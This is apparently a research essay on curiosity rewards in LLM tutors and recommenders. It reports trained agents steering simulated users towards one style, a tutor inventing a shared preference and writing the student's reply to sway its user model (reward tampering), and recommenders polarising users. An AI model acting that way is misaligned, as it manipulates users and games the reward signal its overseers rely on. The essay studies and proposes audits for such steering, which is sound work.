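### Predictable users in recommender systems

Researchers raised this concern about recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for people's feeds, before anyone applied it to dialogue agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system trained to maximise clicks gains by making its users more predictable. He repeated the argument in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) and added that people with extreme tastes are probably easier to predict, so he expected such systems to increase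 polarisation. He based this on theory and simulations, and said the companies' secrecy prevented large-scale tests.

This is better evidence for an incentive than for what platforms have done to their users. Changing people's tastes is slow and uncertain, and a recommender can often earn more clicks by showing them what they already like. An entropy reward creates a more direct incentive because it goes up as soon as the user model becomes more certain, while a recommender benefits from predictable users only through their clicks.

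In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their program made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

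The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles. For right-wing users it swapped the two kinds of article, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who had not been part of its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

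The simulation shows that an algorithm can find this strategy where it works, but not whether it works on real people, since Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. Training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy, even though a far less manipulative rule earned a similar total. That rule recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. The two strategies would therefore be hard to tell apart by score alone.

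Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why remedies such as the envelope do not directly apply. These remedies stop an agent from tampering with its own estimate of the goal, but they assume that the hidden facts behind the goal do not affect what happens next. A user's preferences do, because they determine what the user clicks on. The agent can therefore change the user whose behaviour is scored without changing the reward formula. Using a student type recorded before the lesson would fix a tutor's curiosity reward, but the task reward could still rise if a converted student sounded more enthusiastic.

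In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what users can lose when a recommender changes their preferences. Their simulated users made more consistent choices when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to please. A recommender that planned ahead moved users towards such preferences and earned an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers rescored the chosen items by the users' original preferences, the recommender that planned ahead scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less.

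Testing what somebody likes may change what they like. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model people whose tastes move towards the things they consume and enjoy. Liking runs from −1 to 1, and any item that a person likes at all will become a favourite if the system recommends it often enough. With a step size of 0.5, which sets how far one recommendation can move a person's taste, liking for an item rises from 0.1 to 0.985 after ten recommendations. High ratings are then easy to get and are weak evidence of what the person wanted at first. If students behaved at all like this, trying a few experiments to see whether a student enjoyed them would partly create the preference the teacher was looking for.

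All of this assumes that we can separate changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway. People's tastes change constantly, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender tied to an old record would badly serve someone who had since become interested in politics. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean for preferences to change "naturally". Their ideal is a person who could consider all the available content without a recommender choosing for them. Since no such person exists, they instead use the changes that happen under random recommendations, and penalise a system for departing from them.

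Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find this substitute inadequate. They observe that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. They add that people welcome some changes even when the system caused them. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Identifying the cause of a change therefore does not show whether the person would object to it.

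The causal part is easier to establish for a single lesson than for a feed that somebody reads for years. A developer can ask students what they prefer before the lesson, assign some of them at random to a teacher who follows their requests, and ask everyone again afterwards. Little else is likely to change their preferences in ten turns, and anything that does should affect both groups alike.

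## What happened when such agents were trained

Wan and colleagues trained these agents on a teaching task called Education Dialogue. To build it, Shani and colleagues drew a topic and some traits from lists, then asked Google's Gemini Ultra to write both sides of a whole lesson at once. The prompt described how the student liked to learn, sometimes adding that the student "gets anxious otherwise", and specified that the teacher did not know this beforehand. It also gave the teacher a favourite way of teaching.

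The teacher's and student's preferences can clash. In one sample lesson on the periodic table, a teacher who prefers lecturing turns down every request for a discussion until the student gives up. In another, the teacher says, "I usually prefer to lecture, but we can try a discussion for today," and the student ends up understanding the material. The team then trained smaller models on these lessons to play the teacher and the student. The teacher model had therefore seen teachers state their own preferences before any curiosity reward was used.

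Wan and colleagues simplified the task to two types of student and gave every curiosity reward the same weight of 9. Even with the same weight, the size of the reward varies greatly between formulas. If a teacher brings the user model to 95% certainty in the first turn and keeps it there for ten turns, with the discount of 0.95, Ent adds about 36 points to the lesson's total and DiffEnt adds only about 2.7.

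### Win rates for each type of student

Wan and colleagues measured personalisation by having Gemini compare pairs of lessons and pick the one better suited to the student's true learning style. The most useful comparison is with the baseline, a teacher trained on the task reward alone. A 50% win rate means the curiosity reward made no difference on balance.

| Version of the paper | Reward | Story students | Hands-on students | Average |
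|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ent | 0.5% | 96% | 48.25% |
| July 2025 | Ent | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| July 2025 | DiffEnt | 0% | 96% | 48% |

For story students, the teachers with an entropy reward lost almost every comparison. The averages in the table obscure this because they weight the two types of student equally, which gives these teachers a score of 50%, the same as a copy of the baseline would get.

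A teacher who ignores the student will tend to produce an average near 50% whatever it teaches. Suppose it gives a hands-on lesson with probability h to everyone and a story lesson otherwise, and that each lesson beats the baseline with the students who like that style and loses with the rest. Its win rate is h among hands-on students and 1 − h among story students. The average is then

[h + (1 − h)] / 2 = 0.5

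for any value of h. The three results in the table are close to what this model gives when h is 1.

Win rates show which lesson the judge preferred, but not by how much. A teacher whose lessons were only slightly more hands-on than the baseline's could also score 100% with one type and 0% with the other, if the judge noticed the difference every time. The rates therefore show that the teachers favored the same style with nearly everybody, but seeing how strongly they favored it requires reading the lessons themselves.

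The three accuracy rewards, Acc, DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc, did better. Wan and colleagues report on their project page that all three significantly improved personalisation over the baseline. Under the simple model above, a teacher that ignores the student cannot do this, so the result is evidence that these teachers adapted. It is not conclusive, because the baseline had drifted into a mixed style, and a teacher that gave every student a good story followed by a good experiment might beat it with both types of student. Counting how many story students and how many hands-on students got a story would settle whether the teachers adapted.

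Later work also supports rewarding correct beliefs. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* reports gains at every model size tested. Its method scores each turn against the same turn in other attempts, so a good early question still earns credit even if the attempt ends badly.

### Where the April and July results disagree

InfoGain, which rewards any change in the belief, won 74% of its comparisons with the baseline in the April version of the paper by Wan and colleagues. That made it look like a reward that personalises well without any labels. In the July version it won only 7%, which is far worse than having no curiosity reward.

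A 67-point gap is too large to come from the random choice of test lessons. A rate of exactly 0.5%, like Ent's in April, requires at least 200 comparisons for that type of student. If each type had 200 comparisons, the standard error of a 74% win rate would be about two points.

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different agents by chance, because the early lessons that happen to score well shape the rest of training. InfoGain may be especially prone to this, because a run that happens to find lines that swing the belief back and forth could end up very different from one that never finds them. A change in the settings or in the choice of the final model could also have caused such a difference.

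The July figure also differs in kind from the results for Ent. If 7% is an average over equal numbers of both types of student, the win rate was at most 14% for each type. A teacher who gave everyone the same hands-on lesson would still have pleased the hands-on students, but the InfoGain teacher evidently pleased neither group. One possible explanation is that its lessons kept changing direction.

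Wan and colleagues give a single number for each reward, with no range across training runs. Repeated runs would show which figure is typical. Shani and colleagues had trained each method on the same task with three random seeds and compared every run of one method with every run of another. In a second task, where the agent sells cars, they used five seeds and reported confidence intervals.

The finding about entropy rewards is better supported than the one about InfoGain. Ent produced the same one-sided pattern in both texts, and DiffEnt produced it again in July. The paper by Wan and colleagues later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version describes a reward that encourages the agent to improve "its user model's accuracy", which fairly describes the accuracy rewards but not the entropy rewards.

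### What happened in the lessons

In the April text's playdough lesson, the student has stated two conflicting preferences by their second reply, and the lesson fits the more recent one. Without the opening exchange, it would look like a well-personalised lesson for a hands-on student.

The student's first request, for "stories and games", was less clear-cut than the label "stories" suggests, because games are also an activity. The teacher might have been responding to the word "games", though modelling with playdough is quite different from the story about a video-game character that the student went on to suggest. That explanation fits the photosynthesis lesson in the July text better. There, the DiffEnt teacher responds to a similar request with a role-playing simulation, which has a plot and is a sort of game, and only later moves on to building a model of a plant.

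More strangely, the teacher in the photosynthesis lesson writes a line for the student, "I prefer interactive learning!", before the student has replied. The teacher may have learned to do this because it moved the user model's belief, or the habit may be left over from the training data. Shani and colleagues had Gemini write both sides of each lesson in one go, and a small model trained on such text may continue into the other speaker's turn. The wording is some evidence for the second explanation, since "interactive learning" is one of the student preferences in their original task but is not the name of either student type in the simplified one.

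Both explanations may be true, because an accidental habit that raises the reward will become more common in training. To test whether the entropy reward contributes, a developer could count how often the teacher writes the student's lines in lessons from the model before reinforcement learning, from the baseline and from the DiffEnt teacher. If the habit is equally common in all three, the entropy reward did not contribute to it.

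The same caution applies to the playdough teacher's "I actually prefer". Teachers in the original dialogues talk like this because their prompts gave them preferences, but this does not explain the word "too".

Two lessons are too few to show how common these moves were. The win rates imply that nearly all story students got lessons that suited them worse than the baseline's. In some of those lessons the teacher may have attributed statements to the student that the student never made, and in others it may have just started an experiment and continued.

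### The same rewards in a task with a right answer

In the exercise task, Wan and colleagues trained a health adviser that receives the task reward only when it recommends the strategy that fits the user's written profile. The entropy rewards worked well on this task.

| Agent | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54% |
| Task reward only (baseline) | 68.5% |
| Task reward and Ent | 82% |
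| Task reward and DiffEnt | 84% |
| Task reward and DiffAcc | 87.5% |

The ranking among the last three is uncertain. A rate of exactly 68.5% requires at least 200 test conversations, and with 200 the standard error of the difference between DiffEnt and DiffAcc is about 3.5 points, the same size as the difference itself. Ent beat the baseline by 13.5 points, about three times the standard error of that difference. So in this task the adviser got most of the benefit of a curiosity reward even when that reward didn't use the true type.

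Wan and colleagues suggest that the baseline had memorised which strategies went with which superficial user details in training, and that these links failed with new users. Advisers with a curiosity reward learned to ask questions that distinguish one kind of user from another. This would explain why an ungrounded reward could help. If asking questions is the easiest way to reduce the user model's uncertainty, a reward for certainty encourages the adviser to ask them.

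The task reward also makes false certainty expensive. Let w be the weight of the entropy reward, ΔC the extra certainty that steering produces, R the task reward for a correct recommendation, and Δp the fall in the chance of being correct. Steering raises the total reward only if

w ΔC > R Δp

In a simplified case, there are two types of user, no discounting, and DiffEnt's weight is 5. Honest questions bring the user model to 90% certainty, and the adviser is right 90% of the time. Steering everyone towards one type raises the certainty to 95%, but the adviser is right only half the time. The extra certainty is 0.127 nats, which adds 0.63 points of reward, and Δp is 0.4. Steering therefore yields more total reward if a correct recommendation is worth less than about 1.6 points. In the teaching task the right-hand side is zero, so any extra certainty increases the total reward.

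A task reward with a right answer therefore prevents steering only if it is large enough compared with the curiosity reward. The success rates suggest that it was large enough here, or that the agents never found a way to steer these users during training.

The second possibility deserves some weight, because the tasks differ in more than the task reward. The adviser has to find out facts about the user as well as preferences, and a simulated user is probably less willing to agree to a false fact about itself than to an experiment with a balloon. The user models may also differ, since Wan and colleagues allow them to be trained or prompted, depending on the task. The success rates are also averages over all users, so an adviser that always failed the same sixth of users and succeeded with the rest would score 83%.

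### A film recommender rewarded for certainty

In a more recent experiment, an entropy reward worked with no labels in the reward. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to recommend films in conversation. The program measures uncertainty without a separate user model, by prompting a language model several times to list the films the user would like, given the conversation so far. The recommendations are more certain when the same few films keep coming up, especially near the top of the lists. The reward for a turn is the fall in the entropy of these recommendations between one user message and the next. A second version measures the fall up to the end of the conversation.

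For training and testing, Claude Sonnet 4 played users based on recorded conversations between people. Each recording came with at least one film that the real user had accepted, or hadn't seen but liked the sound of. On ReDial, the larger of two datasets, the untrained model recommended such a film in 25.35% of simulated conversations, and the best model trained with the entropy reward did so in 32.83%. A competing reward, which combined a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was with a check for the right film, reached 30.03%. On the smaller dataset, INSPIRED, the best entropy model scored 27.94% and the competitor 26.60%, a difference about as large as the reported variation. All figures are averages of three runs.

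The setup gave Bai and colleagues' recommender little chance to discover steering. Wan and colleagues' teacher tried new lines throughout training and kept whatever raised the reward. Bai and colleagues generated and scored conversations beforehand, then trained the recommender either to imitate high-scoring ones or to prefer the better of two replies, so training could not reward a tactic that never appeared in those conversations. The recommender's simulated users also had a record of what they liked, and they ended the conversation once they got the right film.

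The reward still has a weakness like the one in the teaching task. The program draws up its lists from the conversation, which includes the recommender's own suggestions. If the recommender names five films and the same five then turn up in every list, the entropy falls even though the user has revealed little. Bai and colleagues observe that suggesting films first and then asking for an opinion can reduce uncertainty effectively, and it often will, because people react to examples. However, their hit rates don't separate users by taste, so a recommender that guided everybody towards popular comedies might raise the overall rate while serving some users worse.

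### Did the teacher exploit the user model or settle into one style?

Wan and colleagues explain the one-sided lessons by saying that the policy "attempts to convince the classifier", meaning the user model, that every student is of one type. The lessons can also be explained by training, since lines that made the user model certain earned more reward and so became more common. This explanation doesn't require the policy to represent the user model in any way.

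A simpler explanation for the teacher's drift towards experiments doesn't involve the user model. Reinforcement learning often narrows a language model's output to a few styles that score well. The task reward is based on instructions that call for a teacher who encourages "active participation", and a balloon experiment shows participation more plainly than a student listening to a story. If the teacher drifted towards experiments for this reason alone, the win rates would be the same. The entropy reward would then have contributed only by failing to stop the drift, and an accuracy reward would also fail to stop it.

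Some of the evidence fits the simpler explanation well. The baseline, which had no curiosity reward, also fell into a single style. Wan and colleagues call it "role-playing video" and note that it matches neither type of student but earns a "spuriously high" task reward. An entropy reward does not itself favour either type, so something else must have caused the drift towards hands-on lessons. The task reward is as obvious a candidate as the students' readiness to agree. All three results in the table lean the same way, but this is weak evidence, since three coin tosses also come out alike one time in four.

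Ent gives about 13 times as much reward as DiffEnt for holding the same certain belief through a ten-turn lesson, yet the two produced almost the same win rates. This doesn't show that the entropy reward had no effect, because win rates of 0% and 100% cannot become more extreme, even with a stronger incentive.

The baseline is also the main problem for the simpler explanation, that the task reward alone led to hands-on lessons. It had the same task reward but did not end up teaching with playdough, so adding the entropy reward changed the outcome of training. If the baseline had also learned to give hands-on lessons, the teachers with an entropy reward could not have beaten it in 96% or more of comparisons for hands-on students.

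The most plausible account combines the two explanations. A "role-playing video" is partly a story and partly an activity, so it probably leaves the user model uncertain between the types, which yields no entropy reward. Adding that reward therefore pushes the policy away from such mixtures and towards one type or the other. The task reward, or the student's readiness to agree, then determines which. On this account, Wan and colleagues are right that the entropy reward caused the one-sidedness, but that reward does not explain why the students ended up with experiments instead of stories.

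### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The right fix depends on what makes the lessons one-sided. If the entropy reward is the cause, replacing it with a grounded curiosity reward removes the cause. If the policy is instead settling into a style that the task reward favours, the lessons would stay one-sided even without the curiosity reward, and the designer would need to change the task reward.

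Two checks require no new training. The first is to run the user model over the baseline's lessons and see whether its belief stays near 50/50, as the combined account predicts. The second is to record the belief twice in each turn of the DiffEnt lessons, after the teacher's line and after the student's reply. If much of the gain in certainty comes before the student replies, the reward is coming from the teacher's own words. This second check can't show whether the reward shaped the policy, because the task reward might have happened to favour a style that also makes the user model certain.

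Stronger evidence would come from training the teacher again with one part changed.

| Change to training | If the entropy reward drives one-sided lessons | If the task reward alone drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the task reward and keep the entropy reward | They remain | They disappear |
| Take each lesson's entropy reward from another lesson chosen at random | They disappear | They remain |
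| Compute the belief only from the student's answer to a fixed, neutral question | They disappear | They remain |
| Rewrite the task reward to favour attentive listening | They remain, in either style | They switch to stories |

Swapping entropy rewards between lessons is the cleanest of these changes because the teacher still receives rewards of the usual size and variability, but they are unrelated to what it wrote. The baseline can't replace this control because it has no added reward, and a large, noisy reward can alter training even if it carries no information.

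Rewriting the task reward, together with that swap, would test the combined account. If the task reward picked the side, the account predicts that lessons will be nearly all stories with the real entropy reward. With the swapped reward, it predicts another blend, perhaps a narrated demonstration.

It would also help to run the teaching task with a task reward that depends on the student's true type. The teacher and the health adviser currently differ in subject, users and task reward. If DiffEnt stopped producing one-sided lessons when only the task reward changed, this would confirm Wan and colleagues' explanation for the contrast between their two tasks.

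Each of these experiments needs several runs, given what happened to InfoGain between April and July. Even six runs of the original DiffEnt setup would be informative, because if chance alone decided between stories and hands-on work, all six would lean the same way only about 3% of the time.

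## Deciding whether a case of steering is manipulation

Even if new training runs showed exactly why the lessons became one-sided, an auditor would still have to decide whether to call them manipulation. Wan and colleagues hesitate to use the word. They write of "controlling behavior" when they discuss the results, and put "manipulation" in quotation marks in their notes on the July 2025 transcripts. The word is an accusation, and in the European Union it can be a legal one, because the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) ties the prohibition to techniques used "purposefully", and it isn't obvious that a language model trained by reward has purposes.

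### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the philosophy of manipulation. Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what lies between the two.

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. A surgeon may influence patients this way by mentioning a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because patients then agree more often. The view remains common in research on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. But nagging and guilt trips are also manipulative, and they are easy to notice. Requiring only the intention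 to be hidden doesn't help much, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what the teenager wants. Ashton and Franklin also hold that an influence can be manipulative when its target knows about it and understands how it works.

Other philosophers say that a manipulator makes someone's reasoning go wrong, by giving them a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason that looks like a good one. This account covers Iago, who tricks Othello into jealousy, but does not easily cover nagging, which need not deceive anyone. A third group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. A child who agrees to a teacher's experiment may be in much the same position.

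Noggle himself proposes that manipulation works by causing mistakes, which include false beliefs and giving in against one's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition fits every case and instead identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples. For practical purposes, Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Her advice suits an auditor because a finding such as "The teacher attributed a preference to the student that the student had not stated" stays true even if the definition of manipulation changes.

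### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four features of manipulation that researchers might be able to measure in a machine, and identifies problems with each.

| Mark | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | The system may never act on the incentive, or may copy manipulative behaviour from its training text without having one |
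| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour affects an objective | Researchers have not agreed on how to detect this |
| Covertness | People do not know how the system is trying to change them | Almost everybody is ignorant of something about an AI system |
| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Somebody must decide what would otherwise have happened and what "better off" means |

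Incentive is the easiest of the four to establish for a curiosity reward, because a designer can see it in the formula. But an incentive to influence people is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. This system has an incentive to change what students believe, which it needs to be useful.

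Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. On this account, people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, while people who know about it and do not agree are being coerced. It is hard to say what people must know for an influence not to be covert. A student may not know how the tutor chooses its words, how training shaped it, or even that it is a machine. If ignorance of the training were enough, nearly every conversation with a language model would be covert. A narrower test, which suits a tutor better, is whether the student could tell from the conversation that the tutor was moving away from the request, and why. Asking students afterwards is unreliable because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them.

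### What intent can mean for a trained policy

Intent is the hardest criterion to apply, and it has two serious interpretations here. On the planning view, which Carroll and colleagues adopt, a policy intends to influence a student only if it does something like reasoning about the effect of its words. On the selection view, it is enough that training made the words common because of their effect.

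Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Ashton that makes the planning view more exact. A system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The steering teacher could have said other things, and it received more reward for what it did say. It sees whether the student agrees, but it never receives the user model's probabilities, so it could at most infer from the text that the user model had become certain. By this definition, the teacher more plausibly intends to get the student's agreement than to convince the user model. Whether it foresees the agreement is unknown, because we can't yet read the policy's predictions about students from its weights, though future tools may make this possible.

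The selection view can be applied without such tools. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A developer could retrain the teacher in a setting where leading remarks have no effect on the belief. If the remarks then disappear, they had become common because of their influence. The view also excludes accidents. A teacher intends something by a misleading remark if it makes the remark routinely because the reward went up, but not if it makes the remark once while trying out lines at random.

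Noggle offers an example that favours the selection view. An algorithm tries many versions of a website and keeps those that get more people to vote for a certain candidate. If a person had chosen the same designs for the same reason, most of us would call it manipulation. People can also manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

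The selection view alone counts too much as manipulation. An entropy reward also makes honest questions common because of their influence, since they get students to talk and the answers change the user model's belief. Michael Klenk's account offers a way to distinguish such questions from manipulation. He describes a manipulator as careless about whether the influence shows people any real reason to do what the manipulator wants. An entropy reward builds a similar carelessness into training, because it does not depend on how the teacher made the user model certain.

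That carelessness can also lie with the people who chose the reward. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for intent when a machine has none of its own, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. As in the law of negligence, foreseeable effects can count even if nobody wanted the harm. Wan and colleagues did not set out to build a teacher that ignores requests for stories. But anyone who combines an entropy reward with a task reward that ignores the student's type after reading their paper can foresee that this may happen.

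### Four cases

Suppose a student learning about the heart asks for a story. The teacher suggests building a heart from playdough instead, explains that this will make the heart easier to understand, and offers to return to stories if it doesn't help. The teacher hides nothing and gives a relevant reason. If the student is convinced and now asks for hands-on work, the teacher has steered the student by persuasion. If the student is not convinced and the teacher goes ahead anyway, the record can still show a preference for stories, so the teacher has refused a request without steering anyone. The verdict would be different if the teacher had made up the reason, or if the student, like the patient with the drug, had agreed only for fear of disappointing the teacher. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from a transcript that contains only the word "Okay".

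The playdough teacher's "I actually prefer hands-on learning too" is harder to defend. The student can read every word, so it is not hidden influence in the strict sense, although the student can't see its effect on the record. It fits the accounts based on bad reasoning much better, because a preference the teacher doesn't have is a bad reason for the student to choose experiments. Most of the accounts above would support calling this manipulation if the student were a real child. In the experiment, the teacher used a manipulative technique, but no person was manipulated because the student was a language model.

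Writing the student's reply, as the photosynthesis teacher did, is wrong in a different way from manipulation. Accounts of manipulation concern influence on what people think or choose, and the invented reply could mislead the user model without affecting the student at all. Noggle retells a story by Joel Rudinow in which a man fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him. The psychiatrist does not, but she has to admit him under the hospital's rules once the officer asks. The man deceives the officer, but he gets past the psychiatrist by gaming the system. A teacher that puts words in the student's mouth is also gaming the system. This is closer to what Carroll and colleagues call reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. It can be worse for the student than a leading remark, because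 a student who never sees the invented reply cannot object to it. If the student does see the reply and goes along with it, it is also a leading remark.

Finally, a teacher may have collapsed onto one style, giving everyone experiments without saying anything false about what they asked for. On the planning view, this teacher has no intent to influence, because a policy that treats everyone the same need not predict anything about anyone. On the selection view, the answer depends on why experiments became common during training. The teacher meets the condition if they became common because they made the user model certain, but not if they did so because the task reward favours lively lessons. The teacher does not mislead or pressure students in either case, so this would not be manipulation on most accounts. It would still be bad teaching for students who wanted something else, and it could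 leave more students badly served than an occasional false "too" would.

### If the student would learn better another way

All of this assumes that the student's preference is worth respecting. A sceptic could reply that learning styles are a poor guide to learning, and that a teacher who overrides them may be helping students.

The sceptic is right about the evidence. In 2008 the psychologists Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork argued that to test whether matching teaching to learning style works, researchers must sort students by style, assign them at random to different kinds of teaching, and give everyone the same exam. Matching is worthwhile only if the results cross over, with each group learning more from its own kind of teaching. If every group learns more by doing experiments, for example, there is no reason to sort students. The psychologists found plenty of evidence that people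 have preferences but virtually none for a crossover.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, give the most favourable recent estimate. They combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching improved results by about 0.3 standard deviations. However, only five of the studies met their quality standards, and only 11 of the 42 measures of learning (26%) showed a crossover, in which both groups did better with matched teaching. Chance would produce about the same proportion, because if matching had no effect and each group was equally likely to do slightly better or slightly worse with it, both would do better a quarter of the time.

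Other reviews are even less favourable. John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary drew on 17 meta-analyses and estimated the effect of matching at 0.04, close to zero, according to the abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). The Education Endowment Foundation, which reviews research for schools, found no studies good enough to include when it updated its page on learning styles in October 2025. Students don't seem to rely on their styles much either. In a study described in Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"*, nearly 70% didn't study the way their reported style recommended.

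Most of this research compares pictures, text and speech, so it bears only indirectly on stories and playdough. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found just one study with a hands-on group, in which medical students learned to insert an intravenous needle. Students who preferred hands-on learning did about half a standard deviation better when an instructor guided their hands. Those who preferred watching or listening did no better with their own method, and perhaps slightly worse. The result is uncertain because the groups had only about 50 to 60 students, but it would make sense if guiding the hand is simply a good way to teach a manual skill.

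A teacher may have good reason to override a request for stories, but an entropy reward does not specifically favor overriding it for good reasons. Suppose experiments raise every student's quiz score by five points. A teacher that pushes everyone towards experiments then helps them all, but it would earn the same entropy reward if experiments lowered every score by as much. The task reward does not correct this, because the instructions behind it specify qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic".

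A developer who cares more about learning than about preferences should reward learning, for example by basing the reward on a quiz after the lesson. The teacher could then accurately record that a student likes stories, choose an experiment anyway, and explain why. Steering makes that record inaccurate, which makes it harder to discover later that students who like stories do badly with experiments. Even if quiz scores improve, the teacher may still have manipulated students. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, and evidence that "nudges" help people has not settled the debate about whether governments may use them.

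### A working rule

An auditor can measure steering by recording students' preferences, and the user model's belief about those preferences, before and after lessons with the trained teacher and with a neutral one. If the students' preferences move further from where they started with the trained teacher than with the neutral one, the difference counts as steering, whatever its cause and whether or not the students benefit.

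Manipulation takes a further judgement about how the steering worked and where it came from. A reasonable rule is to call it manipulation when both of these conditions hold:

- The teacher moved the student by misleading them, by putting pressure on them, or by an influence they could not easily notice.
- Training made the behaviour common because of its influence, or the developer could have foreseen that it would.

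If only the record has changed, the teacher has falsified the record, and the auditor should say so without claiming that the teacher manipulated the student. Harm affects how urgent the problem is but not what to call it. Someone who holds the planning view will also want evidence of a plan. Nobody has any for the teachers in these experiments, so that person would have to conclude that manipulation has not been shown, although the measurement of steering would be the same.

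Counting techniques separately from results also helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It reports a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques, separately from its efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A tutor that regularly invents shared preferences but seldom changes a student's mind would have high propensity and low efficacy. An auditor who measured only efficacy would rate it less dangerous than a tutor that often changes students' minds with true and relevant reasons.

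## Testing a trained agent for steering

A designer can see the incentive to steer in the reward formula, but only the trained agent's behaviour shows whether it acts on that incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three stages in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the training method would find that behaviour given enough practice, and pursued if the trained system behaves that way. An entropy reward makes the incentive to steer present, and an auditor tests whether the trained agent pursues it.

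Krueger and colleagues built small tasks, called unit tests, with an intended and an unintended way to score well. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A program trained with an ordinary learning algorithm didn't use this loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With a large population, the program often used the loophole, although the scoring rule was the same.

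Wan and colleagues chose among saved copies of a teacher by their curiosity reward, which is a milder form of the same selection. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests whenever the developer changes how it trains or selects the agent, even if the reward stays the same. Testing several training runs also helps, because results can differ between runs. In the second unit test of Krueger and colleagues, one algorithm settled on the unwanted strategy in only three of five runs.

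### Split every score by the user's starting type

The auditor needs equal numbers of story students and hands-on students, and a record of which is which. The training program already has this record for simulated students. Real students have to answer a question before the lesson so that the auditor can record their type.

The July 2025 text of Wan and colleagues gives these win rates against the baseline:

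| Reward | Story students | Hands-on students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGain | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| DiffAcc | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| DiffLogAcc | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Acc | 92% | 92% | 92% |

InfoGain failed with both types. The DiffAcc teacher's advantage came almost entirely from story students, since 51% is hardly better than a coin toss.

A win rate also depends on the lesson it competes with, so the auditor should count what each student got. Somebody who does not know the students' types labels every lesson as mainly stories, mainly hands-on work or a mixture. With 100 students of each type, the counts might be:

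| Teacher | Student's starting type | Stories | Mixture | Hands-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts | Stories | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Adapts | Hands-on | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| One-sided | Stories | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| One-sided | Hands-on | 1 | 4 | 95 |

Two rows that look alike are a sign of steering. With the teacher that adapts, story students are 83 percentage points more likely than hands-on students to get a story, while with the one-sided teacher the difference is 1 point. A blend such as the baseline's "role-playing video" would appear in the middle column.

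This count doesn't show whether a teacher talked students out of stories or never listened to the students at all. It can also miss steering that affects only some students of a type. If a teacher overrides only the students who agree to everything, the average for story students may still look acceptable. Splitting the counts again by how readily students agree can help reveal this.

### Check whether the average belief drifts

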